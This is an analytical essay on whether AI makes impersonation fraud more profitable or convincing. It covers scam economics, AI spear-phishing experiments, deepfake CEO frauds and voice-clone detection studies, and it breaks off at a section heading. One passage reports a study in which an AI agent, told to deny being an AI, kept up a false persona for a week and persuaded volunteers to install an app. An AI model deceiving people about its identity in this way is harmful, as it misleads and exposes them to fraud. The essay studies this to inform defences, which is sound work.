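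Herley answered that scammers did not want more replies. Sending a million e-mails costs almost nothing, but a scammer has to correspond with everyone who answers, sometimes for weeks, and most of them will become suspicious before they pay. Herley called these people false positives, and corresponding with them takes up most of the scammer's effort. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so the people who still reply are those most likely to pay.

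In another invented example, two gangs each e-mail 1,000 people and keep $300 per victim. One tells a plausible story and gets 100 replies and five payments. The other tells an absurd story and gets ten replies and three payments. If every reply costs $20 of a person's time, the plausible story earns $1,500, costs $2,000 and loses $500, while the absurd one earns $900, costs $200 and makes $700. If a program handles the correspondence for $0.50 per reply, the plausible story becomes the better choice, making $1,450 compared with $895 for the absurd one.

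In Herley's model, how selective a scammer should be depends on the cost of a false lead relative to the gain from a real victim. As that cost approaches zero, the scammer should pursue everybody. Automation therefore weakens the protection careful people had from being too expensive to pursue, but only if a program can converse well enough to get the money or to pass a willing victim to someone who can.

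### Getting the money out

Dinei Florêncio, also of Microsoft, and Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that a shortage of "money mules", rather than of stolen passwords, limited bank fraud. Banks can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer once they notice it, so thieves need a mule to receive the transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank takes back the original payment, the mule bears the loss. Thieves had many more stolen passwords than mules, so stealing more passwords would not have let them steal more money.

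The same limit can apply to phone calls. If a gang's launderers can handle only K payments a month, then N × p cannot usefully exceed K. Suppose K is 100 and the payments are $500 each, as before. A gang with skilled mimics who persuade 4 per cent of their targets makes 2,500 calls, which cost $10 each. Each call makes an average profit of $2, so the gang earns $5,000 a month. If it switches to automated calls that persuade only 1 per cent, it makes 10,000 calls and its profit rises to $27,000. The gang calls four times as many people and earns more than five times as much, but victims still lose $50,000 in 100 thefts.

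A richer gang can try to raise the limit by paying its launderers more. The gang in this example could give up at most 50 per cent of its takings without losing money if it used human callers, and 94 per cent if it automated the calls. If better pay attracts more mules, K rises and cheaper calls lead to more thefts. So the limit holds only where mules stay scarce even at higher pay, for example because banks close their accounts faster than recruits can open new ones.

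Laundering takes many people, and voice cloning does not help them open bank accounts. In a case about investment scams, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that two New Yorkers managed more than a dozen people who opened 140 bank accounts in the names of about 45 shell companies. Between 2020 and 2022 they allegedly laundered at least $43 million, or about $300,000 per account.

Fraudsters need accounts to receive the money, and governments can make those accounts harder to use without knowing how the fraudster imitated anyone. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the payment pays half. That gives the bank a reason to look for customers who move money for fraudsters. Cryptocurrency weakens this limit on fraud, because a victim can buy coins and send them to the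 fraudster, and no bank can reverse that payment.

### Phishing by experts and by machines

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Researchers have compared people and AI at phishing more than at any other fraud. These tests are relevant to the model's p and c, but the senders were mostly invented people. The tests therefore measure the work of deceiving people in general, not of imitating a particular person.

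*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, who expected targeted marketing e-mails and were randomly divided into four groups. In the first group, 12 per cent clicked the link in an ordinary scam e-mail. In the second, 54 per cent clicked the link in an e-mail written by human experts. For the third, an AI system searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an e-mail from it, and 54 per cent clicked. The fourth group's e-mails were produced the same way, except that a human could correct the AI's work, and 56 per cent clicked.

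The costs differed far more than the click rates. The researchers spent about 34 minutes on each of four targets, gathering information and writing the message by hand. The AI system did the same work for about four cents a target. They used these figures in a profit model much like the one above, with p split into the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money. They based the second chance on conversion rates in ordinary online marketing, where the median is 2.35 per cent, and assumed that each successful theft brings in $136. They concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. An attacker would first have to spend about $16,120 building the system, and would recover this after 10,213 targets at the median rate.

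This probably overstates the advantage of AI over human writers. The experts wrote a single e-mail, an offer of research work for students of any subject, and sent it to all 25 people in their group. The paper's profit model nevertheless counts 30 minutes of work for each recipient, when half an hour spread over the group is 1.2 minutes per person. With that correction, and using the paper's median rate and its wage for a low-paid country, the human experts would earn about $81 an hour and the AI system about $95. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that one shared e-mail would work less well on a larger and more varied audience, so a machine that writes to each person separately should have a larger advantage there. Their profit model also leaves out laundering and the time it takes to turn a click into money, so it overstates the profit of every method.

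The 2024 results are out of date, because the AI e-mails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates for the same number of people.

A later and much larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), experimented on 7,700 participants. Its system started with only an e-mail address, used it to find personal information and wrote a message from what it found. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. Because the comparison is with generic messages, it cannot show whether AI writes better than a human expert,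 but it does show that tailoring still helps when nobody spends half an hour on each target. Criminals once kept that effort for people worth robbing individually, such as finance directors, but now anyone with an e-mail address can receive a tailored message.

A click is only an early step toward a theft. The person may close the page, the bank may block the payment, or the fraudster may have no way to receive the money. In the model's terms, these experiments show that c has fallen sharply and that p, or at least its first step, has held up. They don't measure m or K.

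### A week with a romance scammer

Romance scams test whether a machine can do the slow work that Herley thought made false leads expensive. A scammer befriends or courts someone over weeks of text messages, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked workers to write the messages.

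Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff found and befriended victims, mostly by following scripts. The rest were managers, launderers, technicians and the senior staff who took the money. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT daily, usually to translate, polish or draft replies. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for brief video calls, to convince victims that the person in the photographs was real.

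The researchers then compared an AI agent with human operators. They told 22 volunteers to expect a week of text chats with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day. One of the two was actually the AI agent, which was instructed to deny being an AI. It broke its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and went offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fraudulent investment. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers, and the human operators persuaded 18 per cent. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

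The gap is about ten people against four. It is better evidence that a machine can do this work than of how much better it does it. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The humans also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and some volunteers may have preferred one to the other. None of the volunteers had to hand over money. Still, the AI kept up a false identity through a week of close contact, and hardly anyone saw through it until the researchers told them that one partner had been a machine.

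The interviews are more useful on cost. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to AI models. The $10 call in the illustration assumed a caller earning roughly a normal wage, but a syndicate that confines its workers and charges them for food and lodging pays far less. Gressel and colleagues expect AI to become the cheaper option as its price falls and police raid more compounds.

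Even then, another limit could take the place of labour. Syndicates hand victims over to senior staff to take the money, a step insiders described as too important to leave to junior workers or software. If there are only so many senior staff, many well-prepared victims would have to wait for them, just as stolen passwords once waited for mules. The syndicate could then choose the richest victims, which would raise v without raising the number of thefts.

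### A mask, a video call and an indictment

Experiments cannot show what happens when millions of dollars are at stake, but three real frauds are similar enough to compare. One used a rubber mask and the other two used AI.

In 2015 and 2016 a gang impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister. Callers claiming to work for him told wealthy people and institutions that France secretly needed money to free hostages held by Islamist militants, and would repay it later. If a target wanted to see the minister, the gang arranged a Skype video call with a man in a silicone mask, who sat in an imitation of a ministerial office with a French flag behind him. Dim light and a poor connection hid the faults in the mask. The gang tried more than 150 targets. Three are known to have paid, including the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of the Ismaili Muslims, and the gang took about €55 million.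 In March 2020 a Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch of organised fraud and sentenced them to eleven and seven years in prison. Another French court had sentenced Chikli in 2015 for earlier frauds in which he phoned company staff and posed as their boss, using only his own voice.

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in London. It mentioned a secret transaction, which made the employee suspect a scam. A video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues removed those doubts. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts before checking with head office.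 When Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, police were treating the case as obtaining property by deception and had announced no arrests.

In the largest of the cases, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on 5 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States has asked for the extradition of all three. No court has tested the evidence, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, according to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026).

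Prosecutors allege that three men and their associates took more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. An employee who could authorise payments would get a message that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. The fraudsters then made a phone or video call, using AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The caller told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major international firm. Another impostor played the lawyer and gave the details of the account to pay. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists the six victims whose losses prosecutors itemised, ranging from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. The six lost about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

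| | Le Drian, 2015–16 | Arup, 2024 | New York indictment, 2024–26 (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person impersonated | Defence minister and his staff | Finance chief and colleagues | Chief executives and outside lawyers |
| Means | Phone calls, silicone mask on Skype | Messages, deepfake video call | Messages, AI voices and faces, scripted calls |
| Reach | More than 150 targets, three known payers | One firm | Thousands of companies |
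| Take | About €55 million | About $25.6 million | More than $129 million |
| People | Two main organisers, with helpers | Unknown | Three defendants, with others |
| Legal response | Organised fraud, prison terms of eleven and seven years | Obtaining property by deception, no arrests announced by May 2024 | Wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, awaiting extradition |

The lies are nearly identical. In each case, someone who seems to have authority asks for a large payment and gives the victim a reason to keep it secret. The victims lost money because they believed the request, and it is hard to name a harm that Arup suffered from a deepfake that the Aga Khan did not suffer from a mask. The law makes little distinction either. Prosecutors could have brought the New York charges against Chikli's gang, and none of the seven counts against each man requires proof that he used AI.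 Comparing these matched cases gives no sign of a new wrong.

The two cases hint at a difference in reach. In one, three of about 150 targets paid, a success rate of roughly 2 per cent. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press account, puts the alleged number of targets in the New York case in the thousands. If the victims whom prosecutors did not itemise lost as much on average as the six they did, there were about 24 victims in all, or about 1 per cent or less of at least 2,000 companies. This fits the model, in which a lower cost per attempt leads to many more targets and a lower success rate. But the calculation rests on allegations and a guess about the average loss, and a gang can also reach thousands of companies by sending more e-mails.

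The division of labour also fits the argument about laundering. Soall is the only defendant whom prosecutors describe mainly as an impostor. They say he played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees from talking to their colleagues. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the release, prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds. The money allegedly went to accounts in nine countries, including Portugal, Singapore and China, before the gang converted it into cryptocurrency. Hazan allegedly boasted of laundering over $400 million in the previous three years, more than three times the alleged take of this fraud. If that is true, the gang had plenty of laundering capacity, and such a gang could use a cheap supply of voices.

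Prosecutors have not named the software or explained how it worked, so nobody outside the case can tell how much of the $129 million depended on it. A person reading from a script could have used voice conversion, or could have relied on an accent and a firm's good name. Comparison with human impersonators suggests that criminals can steal large sums without AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* reported that the same prosecutors' office charged four alleged leaders of a criminal organisation based in Ghana with stealing more than $100 million. They allegedly used romance scams and business e-mail compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or a supplier to redirect a payment, and both methods are older than voice cloning.

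Fraudsters were also disguising their voices with software before cloning became cheap. *Indictment USA v. Habeeb Audu Alade Kazeem Sodiq et al* (2021), filed in federal court that January, describes a calling service that made a fraudster's call appear to come from a bank customer's phone number and could alter the caller's voice to sound more like the customer's. The voice alteration was far cruder than cloning, but a bank clerk who saw the right number on the screen had less reason to listen closely.

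One failed attempt in the New York case shows that a defence can work even after an employee has been deceived. In October 2024 an employee of an investment firm in the city approved a transfer of $2.85 million after hearing from a false chief executive, but the firm's operations department stopped it, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). Better imitation would not have helped the fraudsters at that point. Heaton argues that the whole scheme worked because companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment. Requiring a second person to call back on a known number lowers p whether the fraudster uses a mask or a clone.

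### What the loss figures can show

Large cases make the news because of their size, so they cannot show whether fraud as a whole has grown. National loss figures can, though they were not designed to distinguish between methods of fraud.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes yearly totals of the losses that the public reports to it. These were $10.3 billion in 2022, $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Its report on 2025 separately counted about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of roughly $890 million, or about 4 per cent of the total.

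The 4 per cent could be wrong in either direction. Victims can report AI only if they suspect it, and someone fooled by a perfect clone of her manager's voice may never do so. Other victims may blame AI for a trick by a skilled human mimic because that is less embarrassing. The count also includes fraud that doesn't impersonate a particular person, such as an AI-written investment pitch in the name of somebody who does not exist.

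Business e-mail compromise is the FBI category closest to the Arup and New York frauds. Reported losses from it were about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025. Voice cloning went from a curiosity to a cheap consumer service in those years, yet losses rose by only about a tenth, which inflation would largely explain. Perhaps companies' own payment checks or the need for money mules limited this fraud all along. Or perhaps AI did help fraudsters, but companies improved their defences at about the same speed. The figures fit either explanation, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the lack of a convincing voice was holding such fraud back.

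Losses from investment scams grew much faster, from $3.3 billion in 2022 to $6.6 billion in 2024. Many of these scams are romance scams of the kind Gressel and colleagues studied, in which victims often pay in cryptocurrency and the scammers' work is mostly conversation. AI-written text could help such scams more than it helps a gang that has to find accounts for a $5 million transfer. The timing is weak evidence for this, because losses were already rising steeply before 2024, when AI became the central tool for writing messages, according to insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues.

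The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024, a quarter more than the year before. Impostor scams accounted for $2.95 billion. The agency sorts these scams by whom the fraudster claimed to be, such as a government official, a business or a relative, and has no separate figure for AI. The number of fraud reports barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. If cheap automated calls were the main change, one would expect the opposite, with many more attempts and a lower success rate. But people who hang up on a scam call seldom report it, so these figures could miss a large rise in failed attempts.

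British figures have the same gap. UK Finance, the trade body for banks, reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion in 2024, including £451 million from people who were tricked into making a payment themselves. Losses of this kind were about 2 per cent lower than in 2023, but the number of cases fell by a fifth, so the average loss rose. UK Finance classifies these cases by the story the victim heard, such as a call from the bank or the police, or an instruction from a chief executive, and does not say how many involved AI. To find out, banks would have to record the method as well as the story, but their only witness is the victim, who in most cases could not tell them whether AI was used.

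## Do machine imitations fool people more than human ones?

Banks cannot learn from victims whether a voice was cloned, but experimenters know the source of every recording and can play real voices, clones and human mimics to similar listeners. Their results seem contradictory partly because "realistic" can mean three things. An imitation may sound or look human, seem to be a particular person, or lead its audience to believe or do something. A synthetic newsreader can seem human without imitating anyone in particular, and an audience can recognise a comedian's impression of a president without acting on what the comedian says.

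### Does it sound human?

A human mimic already sounds human, so a voice clone can do better only if people take it for human more often than they do real voices. Some AI-generated faces have passed as human more often than photographs of real people. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in voices. They cloned the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each and asked 50 British listeners to label clips as human or AI-generated. The listeners labelled 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real recordings as human, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate group heard the same real recordings mixed with synthetic voices that weren't copies of anyone. They labelled 81 per cent of the real recordings as human, but only 41 per cent of the synthetic voices.

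These percentages mix listeners' ability to tell voices apart with their readiness to answer "human". Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, F is the share of synthetic voices they call human, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For 62 and 58 per cent, z is about 0.3 and 0.2, so d′ is about 0.1. A d′ of zero would mean that listeners could not tell the voices apart at all. With the invented voices, the average d′ was 1.3. So the clones sounded about as human as people did, but no more so. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, however, which may have made the real voices sound less human than usual.

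Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cleaned their recordings less. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used for the fake Biden calls of 2024. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. In a small follow-up, median accuracy was 57 per cent for clips of people reading a script and 77 per cent for clips of people talking freely. They therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That should help against a recorded message, but it may help less against a swindler who uses software to change his voice as he speaks, because he can answer questions and hesitate like anyone else.

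Earlier research found similar results. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. According to their preprint, *As good as chance*, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and the margin of error (48.9 to 62.1 per cent) included the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did best on audio, at 62 per cent. Training, feedback and help from software raised accuracy to about 65 per cent. But about half of the pooled results concerned still images or text, which need not imitate a particular person, so the average does not measure how well impersonation works.

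Most of these tests used neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls. Two American men and two synthetic voices read the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently, and 22 people sorted the 16 clips into human and AI. They were right 37.5 per cent of the time, but the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, and anyone who answered "unsure" to a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest at random would average the same score. The more meaningful result is the listeners' sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart, which was about zero. Many listeners took "um" and "uh" as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice.

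People who receive real scam calls are often busy or frightened, so one would expect them to do worse than volunteers who are concentrating. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of mild distraction in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* Thirty people heard real and cloned clips of four television newsreaders. In one round they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68 per cent without the extra task and 66 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose to 75 per cent when the clips accompanied news footage that did not show the speaker, perhaps because having something to look at helped people concentrate. Only 11 of the 30 found the digit task harder than listening alone, so the experiment shows little about how well frightened people would detect a cloned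 voice.

### Does it sound like this person?

A voice can sound human without sounding like the person it is meant to copy. Barrington's team tested this likeness with a second group of 304 listeners, who heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *VIPBench*, with 1,290 listeners and newer software that cloned the voices of 100 American public figures. The table shows how often listeners judged that both clips came from the same person.

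| Second clip | Barrington and colleagues, median listener | Tang and Groh, all judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's real voice | 100% | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| A different person with a similar voice or background | 11% | 26% |

The levels differ, probably because Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for one project, while Tang and Groh took theirs from interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies from one occasion to the next. A more informative measure is how far a clone moves listeners from their answer about a stranger towards their answer about the real person. In the first study this is (83 − 11) ÷ (100 − 11), or 81 per cent, and in the second it is (59 − 26) ÷ (69 − 26), or 77 per cent. The calculation is rough, since one study reports medians and the other averages, but it suggests that the clones in both studies were about equally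 good and that listeners could still sometimes hear a difference from the real person.

Most of these listeners did not know the voices. Even when the speakers were public figures, listeners failed to name them in 78 per cent of Tang and Groh's trials.

Software can also imitate how a person writes. 404 Media reported an experiment by Herbold and colleagues (2026) in which chatbots answered questions in the style of particular people. More than half of the participants rated the chatbot's answer as more authentic than the person's own. An imitation can apparently match people's expectations of someone better than the real person does.

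Stevenage, Singh and Dixey (2023), in *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, tested 12 impressions of celebrities by six professionals on 54 students who knew all the celebrities. They also measured pitch, hoarseness and similar features of each voice. On these measures, the impressionist's voice was closer to the celebrity's than the voice of another celebrity of the same sex and roughly the same age and accent in only five of the 12 cases. Several impressionists exaggerated features of the celebrity's voice, which may fit how listeners remember it.

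The students did better than chance overall, but how often an impression fooled them depended on what they could compare it with. When they heard one clip and were asked a question such as "Is this Boris?", four of the 12 impressions fooled most of them. When they heard a real clip and an impression, two impressions fooled most of them if they had to say whether the speaker was the same, and only one did if they had to pick out the celebrity. A phone call is most like the first task, because the caller gives a name and the person who answers can compare the voice only with a memory.

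### Human mimics and machines before the same audience

The experiments above tested either human impressionists or voice clones, and few researchers have tested both on the same people. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), which Sun and colleagues cite, did so with fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The researchers made two versions of each of 16 deepfake videos, one with an actor imitating the president's voice and one with a voice generated by software trained on the president's speech. Each of 302 participants watched 20 videos, including four of each kind of fake.

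The viewers recognised 83 per cent of the actor's versions as fake but only 72 per cent of the software's, so the software's versions fooled them about two-thirds more often. This is the best evidence that machines imitate voices more convincingly than people do, but it comes from one experiment, two politicians and a single set of actors' recordings. The difference between the two versions was statistically reliable for only five of the 16 speeches. The software dates from 2023, and newer programs would probably widen the gap. The test compared only the voices, because software had altered the president's face in both versions.

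Pictures can help a human mimic too. In another of the team's experiments, 206 people tried to tell the presidents' real voices from an actor's. They recognised the actor about 85 per cent of the time from sound alone, but only about 75 per cent when his voice accompanied genuine footage of the president. So a skilled mimic with genuine footage can come close to what software achieved in the other experiment.

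### Suspicion without a prompt

Participants who know that an experiment is about fakes listen for them. Groh's team therefore showed another 200 people some of the same material and asked only what came to mind. They expressed suspicion about 32 per cent of the deepfake videos and 6 per cent of the real ones. With sound alone, they suspected 13 per cent of the fakes, little more than the 9 per cent of real recordings they suspected, even though the voice belonged to a president.

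*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, an earlier British experiment, found that 32.9 per cent of people who saw a deepfake with neutral content noticed something odd, compared with 34.1 per cent of people who saw only genuine videos. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reported that when the researchers asked participants to pick the deepfake out of five videos, only 21.6 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

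### Do people believe it?

A fake that nobody suspects may still be no more persuasive than a written lie. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made political deepfakes with a professional actor and companies in the field, and compared them with the same false stories in text and audio. The deepfakes were about as credible as the other two. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that they convinced more than 40 per cent of a representative sample of Americans that a scandal had happened. The deepfakes also worsened people's opinion of the politician, about as much as other fake news and negative campaign advertisements did.

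*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes an experiment with 443 people that compared homemade political deepfakes with text and synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories of scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent. However, they did not consistently have a greater effect than plain text. Groh and colleagues review a study of a deepfake of a Dutch politician, which viewers found less credible than the real video it was based on and no more persuasive than its text alone.

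A video of someone confessing persuades no better than a headline, perhaps because a recording gives the audience more to check as well as more to believe. In the first experiment by Groh's team, which used an actor's voice, people judged correctly whether a speech was real 57 per cent of the time from a transcript, 81 per cent from audio and 86 per cent from video with sound. In a later experiment with software voices, the figures were 58, 65 and 74 per cent. The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because only people in the first learned after each answer whether they had been right. But the pattern suggests that better imitation removes the clues that make recordings easier to judge than transcripts, so people would have only the words to go on when judging a perfect fake.

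This weakens the finding that deepfakes are no more credible than text. Barari's videos date from 2021 or earlier, and when Groh's team later asked viewers to look for fakes, the viewers recognised 83 per cent of those they saw from Barari's set. A fake that was harder to spot might persuade more people than a headline does, but the gain might still be small. Groh and colleagues cite Wittenberg and colleagues (2021), who found that people were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw a video of it than if they read about it, but that video had only minimal effects on their opinions.

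### Do warnings remove the effect?

A deepfake can influence people even when they accept that it is fake, which suggests that it doesn't persuade only by passing as real. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that used videos of people apparently confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The clip in the first two experiments showed a fictional local politician, according to the supplement to the preprint, *Seeing is Believing*. Many participants still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, even though a warning had told them it was a deepfake, and some of them had accepted the warning.

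Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported similar results from a study in *Communication Research*. Manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected that the footage was fake, and fact-checks did not fully reverse the loss.

These results weaken the case for relying on labels, but do not show that AI is to blame. Psychologists have long known that false information, even in writing, can keep influencing people after they learn it is false. To show that deepfakes are worse, researchers would have to compare them with a video of an actor playing the politician, or a written confession, that carried the same warning. If a labelled dramatisation hurt John Carter's reputation as much, the lasting effect would come from the accusation rather than the technology. Carter is also invented,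 so participants had nothing else to judge him by, whereas voters usually know something about a real politician.

A fuller correction may work better than a label. A follow-up to the homemade deepfake study, with 300 people, tested whether explaining the deception afterwards had worked, and found that the deepfakes caused no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But participants in an experiment hear the explanation from the people who made the fake, who have no reason to lie about it, whereas voters usually get a short label from a platform or a denial from the politician's own campaign.

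### Is it the voice or the story?

If a headline can persuade as well as a deepfake, perhaps impersonators succeed through the story they tell. The gang that posed as the French defence minister succeeded with a rubber mask. Fraudsters rely on authority and urgency whatever voice they use, and a victim who is afraid of arrest may pay little attention to how the caller sounds. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues on telephone scams, in which people often complied despite having voiced suspicion.

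Experiments also suggest that using an AI voice does little to make a speaker seem more trustworthy. Radio Ink's *Study* reported that 1,326 radio listeners rated a professional voice actor and an AI voice almost equally trustworthy when both read the same scripts. Lavan's listeners rated voice clones about as trustworthy as real voices, but slightly more dominant (49 versus 44 on a 100-point scale), which might help a caller posing as a boss.

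But a caller's manner can also affect how real the voice seems. In the scam-call experiment, the most common answer was "human" for all four urgent AI clips but for only two of the four calm ones. The numbers are tiny, but they fit with listeners' comments that emotion sounded human to them. Urgency may therefore both hurry the victim and make a synthetic voice more believable. If so, we cannot cleanly separate the effect of the story from the effect of the voice when a scam succeeds.

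The political experiments are also a poor guide to fraud. A headline about a senator's affair gives the reader the whole accusation, and a recording adds evidence for it. But whether a request for money is believable depends on who is asking. "I need you to make a confidential payment today" makes sense as an order from the chief executive, but not from a stranger. At Arup, the employee paid only after the video call.

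An imitation probably only needs to be realistic enough for the victim to accept the caller's identity. Beyond that, success depends mostly on the pretext, and more realism adds little. When the victim has never met the person impersonated, such as a tax official, any fluent swindler can be convincing enough with their own voice.

### Voices the target knows

An imitation has to be most convincing when the target knows the person well. A mother who gets a call from her daughter believes the caller because of the voice, not a badge or a case number. Such calls are the best reply to the claim that realism adds little, and they are where cloning differs most from human mimicry. Professional impressionists learn the voices of celebrities and politicians, which audiences will recognise. Hardly any can imitate a particular student from Ohio, and someone who wanted to rob her mother could not easily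 find or train one who could. The realistic human alternative to a clone is therefore a stranger who blames a cold or a bad line for sounding wrong.

People are also harder to fool when they know the person being imitated. In experiments described by Stevenage and colleagues, listeners sorted short clips of two television characters by speaker. Those who knew the programme usually heard about two people, while those who had never watched it typically heard six or more, because they mistook changes in one person's voice for different speakers. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of the research, also lists familiarity with the person among the things that affect how well people detect deepfakes.

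She may also explain it away. Gohsen and colleagues summarise a study in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a professor's voice and played it to people who knew him. Despite knowing the voice, they recognised the clone as a fake only 37 per cent of the time. However, a lecturer's voice is less familiar than a daughter's, and the study did not ask anyone to do anything for the professor.

To measure how much a cloned voice adds to the deception, researchers would have to play the same plea for money to two groups, one hearing a clone of a relative's voice and the other a stranger's voice, and compare how many people agreed to pay. None of the experiments described here did this. If the two groups agreed equally often, the pretext would account for the persuasion, even within families. If the clone persuaded many more people, cloning would give fraudsters the trusted voice of a private person,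 which human mimics could seldom offer.

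## Is machine imitation harder to detect than human imitation?

Someone who answers a phone call can only listen, but a bank or a police laboratory can also run a recording through software. Speaker verification compares the recording with known samples and estimates whether the same person is speaking. A deepfake detector estimates whether a machine produced the sound, regardless of whose voice it resembles. Even a perfect deepfake detector would classify a human mimic's voice as human, so only a comparison with the real person's voice could expose him.

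### From a recording to an alarm

A detector for fake speech first turns a recording into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the values in a spectrogram. Many recent detectors take their features from a large neural network that has learned the general patterns of speech. A smaller network, trained on recordings labelled real or fake, then combines the features into one score. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold and treats any recording that scores above it as fake. Video detectors follow the same steps with other features, such as blurred edges where a new face joins the old head, flicker between frames, or lips that don't match the sound.

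A false alarm is a genuine recording that scores above the threshold, and a miss is a fake that scores below it. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but flags more genuine recordings, so researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. They also use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine recording. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that performs at chance.

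A detector with a low equal error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when cloned voices are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them in cloned voices, and its detector has an equal error rate of 1.25 per cent. It catches 99 clones but also flags about 1,250 honest customers, so only about one alarm in 14 is right. At an error rate of 20 per cent, it catches 80 clones and flags about 20,000 customers. The bank could use such an alarm as a reason to ask another question, but hardly to refuse a payment.

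### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

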